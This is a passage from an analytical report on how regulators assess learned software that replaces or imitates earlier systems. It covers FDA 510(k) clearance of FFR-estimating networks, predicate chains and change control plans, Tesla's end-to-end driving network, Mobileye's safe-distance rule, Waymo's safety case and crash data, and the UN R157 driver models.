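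Faulder and colleagues pooled 43 studies of CT-based estimates, some simulated and some learned, and recovered 5,883 pairs of values from the published graphs. On average the estimates were only 0.01 too low, but 95% of the differences fell between −0.23 and 0.21, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.112. If a copy added an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total would rise to about 0.1125. Making the copy more faithful would therefore hardly help these patients, though a better scan or flow model might.

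Still, a copying error of 0.01 could change many classifications. Half of the pooled estimates lay between 0.731 and 0.896, which suggests that about 6% of arteries are within 0.01 of the cutoff. But the estimates are least reliable near the cutoff anyway, and only 67% of classifications between 0.70 and 0.80 were correct. Estimates above 0.90 were much safer to act on, because wire measurements also showed unrestricted flow in 93% of those arteries. It therefore makes sense to give physicians the number rather than just a yes or no.

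Some errors come from the flow model's assumption that the small vessels beyond the narrowing widen normally under adenosine, which they may not do for months after a heart attack. In the two studies of patients with recent heart attacks, accuracy was 70%, compared with 83% overall, though the sample is small and the wire measurement is also less reliable in such patients. A network trained on the model's output would learn the same assumption, and adding another million artificial arteries to the training data wouldn't correct it.

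All these figures may somewhat overstate accuracy. Faulder and colleagues found close ties to the manufacturer in 15 of the 18 HeartFlow studies and 7 of the 12 Siemens ones.

### What the FDA means by substantial equivalence

Most medical devices that need review before sale in the US go through 510(k) clearance, which compares them with an older device. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, puts the share at 98%. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device that the FDA has already cleared for the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the manufacturer must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

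Congress never meant the two devices to be identical. The FDA's 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program* quotes a 1976 House committee report, in which the committee wanted "substantially equivalent" read narrowly where a difference affects safety or effectiveness, and more loosely where it doesn't. But the FDA doesn't let a manufacturer use one predicate for the intended use and another for the technology, a tactic known as a "split predicate", according to National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k) Substantial Equivalence*.

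In April 2022 the FDA applied this test to DeepVessel FFR, a Keya Medical product that estimates FFR with neural networks. The predicate was HeartFlow's flow simulation. The algorithms that calculate FFR are a large part of both products, but the clearance documents, which Innolitics reproduces, conclude that they are the only difference between the two and that this difference raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

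The evidence was better than the wording suggests. Keya tested the product on 311 arteries in 244 patients, comparing its results with measurements from the wire. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 75% for sensitivity and above 70% for specificity. Sensitivity was 86.9% (lower end 80.6%), and specificity was 86.7% (lower end 82.0%). The published percentages imply that DeepVessel missed 15 of 115 restricted arteries and wrongly flagged 26 others.

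Keya had to supply this kind of evidence because the FDA has special rules for flow-simulation software, which appear in the online federal code (eCFR) under *Coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device*. A manufacturer must compare the software's output with a clinically accepted method, across the full range of values and in patients like those it will be used on. The manufacturer must also set and justify any cutoff before the validation study, and show that different operators get consistent results. These rules date from October 2015 and were still in the June 2026 version of the code.

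### How the test differs from an error bound

Substantial equivalence and a worst-case bound require different things to be close, but both let a regulator reuse an earlier judgment. If the old product was acceptable and the new one is close enough to it, the regulator doesn't have to evaluate the new one from scratch.

An error bound would limit the gap between DeepVessel's FFR and HeartFlow's on the same scan. The clearance summary gives no such figure. Keya also didn't disclose there what it trained the networks on, so DeepVessel may not imitate a simulation at all. Substantial equivalence concerns overall safety and effectiveness. Two products could be substantially equivalent and still disagree on 26% of arteries, if each were wrong about a different 13%.

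For artery A, that flexibility is an advantage. A network that gave the correct 0.76 would break any tight bound on its difference from the simulation, which gave 0.84, but it could easily pass the equivalence test. But a new product might do better on average and worse in patients with, say, heavily calcified arteries, and an overall accuracy figure would not show the difference. The special rules partly deal with this by requiring results for separate risk groups.

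The test also has no fixed ε. FDA reviewers decide case by case whether a difference raises "different questions", and reasonable reviewers could disagree about a neural network that replaces a set of physical equations. An engineer can ask whether a simulation's equations suit the patient, but with a network someone also has to ask whether the patient resembles the training data. That looks like a different question of safety, which the test is supposed to rule out. The best reply is that a clinical study comparing the network's results with the wire's addresses both questions, at least for patients like those in the study.

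### Chains of predicates

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later one, so clearances can form chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced these chains for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these AI devices descended from devices that didn't use AI.

Copying errors can add up. If each copy is within ε of the one before, the tenth could be as far as 10ε from the original. Substantial equivalence shouldn't drift like this, because each device has to be at least as safe and effective as its predicate, so every later device should be at least as good as the first. In practice, no study can establish exactly that a device is as good as its predicate. Keya's sensitivity estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 80.6% to 92.7%, so a study of that size could easily miss a loss of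 three percentage points. If the first device detected 87% of restricted arteries and each successor lost three points, the fifth would detect 75%.

Keya had to clear fixed targets of 75% and 70% against the wire, regardless of how well HeartFlow's product performed. Holding every later device to the same targets would prevent a long slide below those levels, which makes it safer than relying on the chain alone.

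HeartFlow's product shows how a chain of predicates can grow. Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis* gives the documents for the product's July 2025 clearance, which lead back through several versions to the one that served as DeepVessel's predicate. That earlier version calculated FFR, and the 2025 version also locates and measures plaque, the fatty deposits in artery walls. To test the retrained plaque algorithm, HeartFlow ran the old and new versions on the same scans from 100 patients and compared both with experts' markings. The new algorithm was more sensitive and had smaller volume errors. This is a good design because a single test measures both the change between versions and the accuracy of each.

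Shapiro defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices. The argument is strongest for small changes to familiar products, where a full new trial would be expensive and reveal little, and where years of use have exposed the predicate's faults. It is weaker when the new device works on different principles, since its faults may differ too. The chain figures are not conclusive, because a device with a non-AI ancestor may still have had a thorough clinical study of its own. The FDA has drafted advice on choosing better predicates, but the draft doesn't change the legal standard.

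### Whether the simulation deserves to be copied

If a developer wants to rely on a network's agreement with a simulation, someone has to show that the simulation is credible. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models recommends that manufacturers first state the question the model will help answer, then consider how much the decision will depend on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. An FFR estimate that a physician weighs alongside a stress test needs less supporting evidence than one used alone to decide whether a patient has a pressure wire inserted.

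The supporting evidence consists of verification and validation. Verification shows that the software solves its equations correctly, for example by checking that a finer mesh gives nearly the same pressure. Validation shows that the answers match measurements. Cardiovascular Business reports that the FDA requires both for software that simulates cardiac implants, to establish its predictive ability.

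The 2023 guidance covers models built on physical principles and excludes machine learning, so it applies to the flow simulation but not to a network that imitates it. The simulation's credibility doesn't automatically transfer to the network. A developer needs to either show that the network matches the simulation on arteries like those of real patients, or validate the network directly against the wire, as Keya did.

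### Approving updates in advance

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after clearance, but filing a new 510(k) for every update would be slow. US law now lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorizes it, they can make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (August 2025). A plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. The guidance also covers labeling and the changes that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). An earlier final version, from December 2024, extended the guidance from machine learning to AI more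 generally but otherwise stayed close to the draft (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

The plan in HeartFlow's 2025 clearance allows three changes to plaque detection: adjusting the training settings for new data, giving the network more three-dimensional context, and tuning how the software processes its output in certain complex regions. Each updated model's sensitivity and volume error can be worse than the original's only within set limits. Its DICE score, which measures how much two outlines overlap, must also stay above 0.7. The score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of both volumes. If an expert and the network each mark 100 cubic millimeters of plaque and 80 of those overlap, the score is 160/200, or 0.8, about what the cleared version achieved.

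HeartFlow has to compare each update with the original model, which prevents the drift that can occur in a chain of predicates. Suppose the limit on lost sensitivity were two percentage points. Five updates could then lose ten points in total if each were compared with the one before, but only two if each were compared with the original. The plan also sets a fixed minimum DICE score, measured against experts, which provides direct evidence of accuracy.

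HeartFlow also freezes and validates each model before release, so every hospital gets the same one, whereas insulin pumps that learn from their own users end up with different models. The plan covers only plaque, so HeartFlow would need to go back to the FDA to replace its flow simulation with a neural network.

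## Learned driving software in place of hand-written code

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. In 2024, the company replaced the hand-written part of the software with a neural network. The network wasn't a copy of the code it replaced, unlike the one in the insulin case, which engineers built to copy an existing algorithm.

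### What version 12 replaced

Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving. Elon Musk gave the same figure in a demonstration reported by InsideEVs. He said version 11 had explicit code for things like roundabouts, while version 12 had essentially none. Highway driving made the same switch later, at the end of September 2024 according to Fortune (2025).

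The network was trained on video, and neither Musk nor the release notes mention using the old code's decisions as the right answers. During the demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer, said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of human drivers fully stop. A network that learns from human driving can learn to roll through stop signs, even if a programmer would have written a rule against it.

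### Whether anyone had verified the old code

There appears to be no public evidence that Tesla or anyone else had verified that the old hand-written code drove safely, and the recall record suggests it wasn't safe. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles because their software could behave unsafely at intersections, for instance by driving straight from a turn-only lane.

As with any flawed reference, a proof that the network stays close to the old code would only carry such faults over.

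Closeness to the old code's output is also a poor measure of how safely a network drives. Suppose a truck has stopped in the road, and the old code steers 2 meters to the left to avoid it while the network steers 2 meters to the right. Their paths are 4 meters apart, and both may be safe. A network that steers straight ahead would be only 2 meters from the old code's path, but it would hit the truck.

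Some networks in cars can be checked against a sound reference. A virtual sensor estimates a quantity such as exhaust temperature from other readings, so that the manufacturer can leave out the physical sensor. Engineers can fit the real sensor to test cars and compare its readings with the estimates. If the exhaust must stay below 900°C and the estimate is always within 15°C of the true temperature, the engine software can reduce power at 885°C. Engineers can't check driving decisions against a sensor in this way, because no instrument measures the right way to drive through an intersection.

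### What the road-vehicle standards cover

Meeting ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, wouldn't have established that the old code drove safely. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) distinguish functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when everything works as designed. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, so a car can meet it and still crash because its designers chose a bad rule.

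Two later standards fill part of the gap. The examples here concern a hypothetical network that detects pedestrians.

| Standard | What the developer has to address | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Danger from hardware faults and software bugs | A memory fault changes one of the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Danger when nothing is broken, including foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
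| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring for the AI component | The training data include too few people in wheelchairs |

The first two both aim to avoid unreasonable risk, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) points out. Neither they nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a general error rate that a network must achieve. Developers have to justify their own targets, and US federal law doesn't require them to follow any of the three.

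### Sale without prior approval

In Europe, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. These standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no test of how well software drives. A company can also send new driving software to cars already on the road without asking a federal regulator first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

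Tesla's Cybercab shows how late federal review can come. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified it and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. On the same day, NHTSA began to examine how Tesla had certified the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency wants to know, among other things, how much Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards don't apply to the car. Even a complete answer would not establish how well the Cybercab drives.

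States can be stricter. California requires a permit for driverless service. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reported in a filing to the state's utilities commission that the motor vehicle department had approved an amended operating domain in November 2025.

### What investigations and crash reports show

Federal investigations of Tesla's software mostly start from complaints and crash reports. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprinted Xinhua report, describes an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas that NHTSA opened in October 2025. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered an intersection on a red light. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun a similar investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility.

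Those reports justify an investigation, but they can't establish a crash rate. Many of the 2.88 million owners may rarely use the feature, and some who see their car run a red light never report it.

Crash reports often omit details needed to judge the software. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the new cases in partly redacted federal filings. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes another fatal crash with redacted details. Autopilot is Tesla's older, more limited system, so a report that doesn't distinguish it from FSD is weak evidence about FSD version 12 or its successors.

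"Engaged" also doesn't mean that the software caused the crash. In Texas, a Tesla drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal crash investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) adds that NHTSA is also investigating.

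Drivers also prevent crashes that the software would have caused, and this probably matters more. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. The car then crashes once every million miles, but without the driver it would crash every 1,000 miles. A good safety record under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the software could drive safely alone.

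Fortune cited a tracking website's figures, which implied that drivers in early 2025 made one critical intervention every 40 miles of city driving, compared with one every 21 miles with earlier versions of the software. If only one in 100 of those interventions prevented a crash, the car on its own would have crashed about every 4,000 miles. The website's data may not be representative, and the software has changed since. Still, the example shows why a developer needs separate evidence that the car is safe on its own before removing the driver.

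Some of that evidence is starting to appear for Tesla's driverless taxis, but so far it is thin. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

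Recalls of supervised driving systems can concern the driver's attention as much as the software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Improving driver attention would not be a remedy for the Cybercab, which is designed to operate without a driver.

### A rule for following distance

A developer without a verified driver to copy can still constrain a learned driver with verified rules. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed such rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules set out a careful driver's duties to other road users, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited.

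The simplest rule gives the minimum gap to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less.

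In an illustrative case, two cars each travel at 25 meters per second (56 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and, in meters per second squared, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8.

- During the response time, the rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 meters and reaches 26 meters per second.
- It then needs 26²/10 = 67.6 meters to stop, for a total of 80.35.
- The front car stops in 25²/16 = 39.1 meters.
- The gap must therefore be at least 80.35 − 39.1, or about 41.3 meters.

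The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must respond as the formula assumes, which lets it stop in time or restore a safe gap, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) extends the formal verification with separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars travelling towards each other.

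Ordinary code can enforce the rule whatever acceleration a neural network outputs, just as it can enforce a cap on insulin doses. If the gap to another car is too small, the code reduces the acceleration. When several cars are nearby, it calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

But the guarantee fails if the assumptions are wrong. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap rises to about 49 meters, and a car that keeps 41.3 may hit it. The developer could assume the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then be 80 meters and other drivers would constantly cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values because they involve a trade-off between safety and traffic flow.

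The rule also depends on the car measuring the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the cameras miss that vehicle, the code cannot apply the formula. Mobileye addresses this by having at least two independent systems detect every object. If each failed once in about 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but fog or glare could affect both systems at once, much as darkness could mislead all three runway cameras.

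Even a perfect implementation of the rules wouldn't prevent every crash. A car boxed in by traffic can't stop another driver from swerving into it. The rules are meant only to ensure that the automated car doesn't cause the crash, though passengers might expect broader protection.

### Waymo's learned driver and its checks

Waymo also uses neural networks to drive, and some of them are learned approximations of other models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do.

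Comparing a student with its teacher could catch faults from the compression, but the teacher is itself a network that nobody has proved safe.

Waymo therefore adds a separate validation layer, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as a hard backstop. The layer checks each path the student proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The company argues that a single network from camera to steering is too hard to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, also says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't reload and try again. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize its competitors' designs, but its argument is reasonable.

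Waymo's check is harder to evaluate than Mobileye's formula because the validation layer uses AI too. Waymo hasn't published a rule that an outsider could work through by hand, or said how often the layer accepts a dangerous path. The model that proposes the paths also seems to supply some of the information for checking them, so if it misses a cyclist, the check could too.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

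*Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes Waymo's safety case as a formal explanation, supported by evidence, of how the company determines that a car is safe enough to drive without a human. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release.

Some of the criteria resemble conventional engineering checks, such as analyzing hazards, verifying requirements and assessing cybersecurity, while others concern driving behavior. Waymo predicts the collision rate at each level of severity and compares it with a human rate. It also checks whether the car obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it stops where it shouldn't. For collision avoidance, engineers run the new software through simulated conflicts that other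 road users start. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that they score each conflict for collisions and serious injuries, then combine the results.

Simulation lets Waymo test rare events without endangering anyone, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a simulator can be wrong about a new version of the software even if engineers have checked that it accurately predicts the old version's crash rate. The new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not react as real people would.

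Favarò and colleagues left out the numerical targets because, they argue, industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the internal boards that judge whether a release is ready. An outsider can therefore see what kinds of evidence Waymo considers, but not how bad a result must be for Waymo to hold back a release.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

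The best public evidence about Waymo's driving comes from its driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
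| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could affect a count this small, but the advantage remains even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is just under nine crashes, or about 85% fewer than 58.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using federally required reports. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two comparisons don't use the adjustment, so the main finding doesn't depend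 on that assumption.

Other vehicles hitting Waymos from behind may explain much of the remaining injury crashes. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half the total, and the reduction for this type is only 48%. The published counts don't separate crashes where the Waymo was in front from those where it was behind.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for humans. The study seems to have counted a different range of crashes, so its 68% reduction isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception,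 whereas Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little or no snow. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. It also can't yet show whether Waymo reduces deaths. By the 3/n rule, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for human drivers.

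The biggest limitation for a regulator is that the total combines many software releases. Suppose the newest release had driven 10 million of those miles and caused injury crashes at twice the usual rate. The overall figure would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70. Waymo uses the crash data to check its earlier predictions and relies on the safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

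Beating the average human is also a fairly modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. In its simulated conflicts, it instead compares itself with a model of a driver who is always unimpaired and watching the road.

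## The model human driver in United Nations vehicle rules

Waymo chose its own model of an attentive driver as a benchmark for its cars. One United Nations regulation includes similar models. Under the regulation's type-approval system, an authority approves a type of vehicle or component before sale, whereas in the US manufacturers certify their own products.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without supervision but can signal the driver to take over. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

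A manufacturer applies to one country's authority and supplies documentation and a representative car. A technical service tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the authority grants approval, the other countries that apply the regulation generally recognize it. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

### How the regulation defines an avoidable collision

The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation makes this testable by setting out when a competent and careful driver could avoid a crash. The most contested case is the cut-in, where a slower car suddenly moves into the lane just ahead.

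For cut-ins, the regulation gives a formula based on the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the gap closes at v meters per second, a system that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds needs a distance of 0.35v + v²/(2×6) to match the other car's speed. Dividing by v turns this distance into a time, so the system must avoid the collision if

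time to collision > v/12 + 0.35.

The time to collision applies at the moment the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters over the lane marking. The other car must also hold a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

An annex adds two mathematical models of a driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated system should avoid it too. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the second model, which uses "fuzzy" logic to grade danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classifying a situation as either safe or unsafe.

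| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| What it reacts to | The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane | The other car's sideways movement could lead to a collision, and the gap is too short for the speeds |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Up to 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

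The careful-driver model brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

### One cut-in and three verdicts

Suppose an automated car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car in the next lane travels at 15 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The slower car drifts sideways at a steady 1 m/s. When it is 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, it is 20 meters ahead of the automated car.

- The careful-driver model takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. The gap shrinks by 11.5 meters in that time, which leaves 8.5.
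- While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 meters and the closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s.
- At full braking, the model needs a further 7.7²/(2×7.6), or 3.9 meters.

It therefore needs about 9.4 meters and has only 8.5, so it crashes. Under this model, the collision is unpreventable.

The formula gives the opposite answer. If the lanes are 3.5 meters wide and the slower car is 1.8 meters wide, its tire is 0.3 meters over the line about 0.8 seconds after the starting point. The gap is then about 12.3 meters, so the time to collision is 1.23 seconds. This exceeds the formula's threshold of 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid the crash. The formula's result takes precedence because the formula is a requirement and the driver models are only guidance.

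The fuzzy model also avoids the crash. It reacts as soon as the slower car starts to drift and begins braking with about 16 meters left, which is enough because even gentle braking at 4 m/s² needs only 14 meters.

Small changes in the gap change the verdicts:

| Gap at the starting point | Careful-driver model | Formula | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | Avoids the crash | System must avoid it | Avoids the crash |
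| 20 m | Crashes | System must avoid it | Avoids the crash |
| 18 m | Crashes | No requirement | Avoids the crash |

The regulation doesn't specify which driver model to follow when their results differ. At 18 meters, a manufacturer could use the careful-driver model to argue that its system was allowed to crash, while an authority could use the fuzzy model to argue the opposite.

### Between copying a system and open-ended testing

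A learned driver doesn't have to imitate either model. At 20 meters, it could brake earlier and more gently, brake later and harder, or steer around the other car if it has the sensors to do so safely. An error bound would count each of these as a deviation from the reference, but here only the result matters. Mattas, Albano and colleagues, who developed the fuzzy model, describe it in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) as a minimum level of performance and stress that "the way of reacting is not dictated".

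This is also more definite than asking a manufacturer to show that its car is safe by any convincing means. Anyone can run the driver models, and the code for the fuzzy model is public, so the manufacturer and the authority can both check the result. Proving safety from crash rates would take far longer. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate of about 225 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars.

A regulator can't work out how many crashes a system will have on real roads from the fact that it avoids a list of crashes. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn that badly chosen requirements could do harm. The driver model has to be a good standard, even if it isn't good enough to control a car. If the model crashes where a careful person wouldn't, the regulation permits crashes that it should rule out.

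### How well the models match real drivers

Mattas and colleagues tested the formula, both driver models and Mobileye's safety rules on drone recordings of German highways. They simulated how each model would have responded to the 99 most severe cut-ins, all of which the real drivers had handled without crashing. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighboring lanes, where no braking was necessary.

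| | Crashes in 99 cut-ins that people avoided | Unnecessary braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 14 | 0 |
| Careful-driver model | 9 | 3 |
| Mobileye's rules | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy model | 0 | 15,782 |

The real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s² in the cut-ins where the formula or the careful-driver model crashed. They had noticed the other car early and slowed a little, which neither model can do. This is good evidence that both models are too lenient, because they treat crashes that ordinary drivers easily prevented as unavoidable.

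The fuzzy model braked unnecessarily for about 6% of the pairs. In the example above, it would start to slow at about 0.7 m/s² even with a gap of 80 meters and eight seconds left before a collision. Such braking is usually mild and causes no problems while the model is only a benchmark. The regulation's version should also react slightly less often, because it assumes gentle braking of up to 4 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² in the study.

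But the recordings contained no crashes, so they couldn't show whether the fuzzy model avoids collisions that a careful person would not. If it does, the standard is too strict. The researchers were also testing their own model, so an independent check would be useful.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the regulation's two driver models on 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded American volunteers' everyday driving. They replaced each driver's braking with the models' responses. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

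The careful-driver model crashed in three events. In the 34 events where it reacted, it typically braked half a second later than the person had. The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, because the model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model never crashed and typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the person. In one event, it started braking for a car that was still two lanes away.

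The sample is small, and it leaves out distracted drivers and those who swerved. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers than to especially careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore react sooner than these people did. This makes the first model's delay harder to defend, and makes it reasonable for the second model to react somewhat earlier than they did.

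Reacting very early can still distort the result. Suppose another car drifts slightly, then swerves across two seconds later. The fuzzy model may avoid the crash only because it had already slowed for the drift, which a careful driver would have ignored. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

### Why the newer rules rely on a safety case

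The driver models cover only three situations: a cut-in, a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and a car ahead that changes lanes to reveal an obstacle. The simulated drivers can brake but not steer. These limits are sensible for a car that stays in its lane on a highway, but a driverless taxi also has to deal with cyclists, unprotected turns, roadworks and police officers directing traffic. Regulators would need a model for each of these, and researchers still disagree about how to model one kind of lane change.

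The United Nations has since taken a different approach for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for these systems on June 24, 2026, as a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Regulation 157 is dated June 24, 2020, and entered into force seven months later. If the new UN Regulation takes as long, it will enter into force around January 2027.

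GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes what the Global Technical Regulation requires of a manufacturer, and the UN Regulation follows the same approach. The hypothetical examples here concern a driverless taxi.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Show that the company finds and controls risks throughout the vehicle's life | An engineer who finds a fault can stop a software release |
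| Testing | Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads | The taxi meets a simulated cyclist 10,000 times and a dummy cyclist on a track 50 times |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system can drive safely in its intended conditions | The argument covers night driving in the rain |
| Monitoring in service | Track performance after sale and report problems | The company reports that taxis keep braking for steam from manholes |

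UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check the safety management system and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. These requirements partly address the worry that a simulator may inaccurately predict how a new version of the driving software will behave.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. The rules can therefore cover far more situations than the driver models do, but an outsider can no longer work through an example to find out whether a system passes, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same safety case.

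The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

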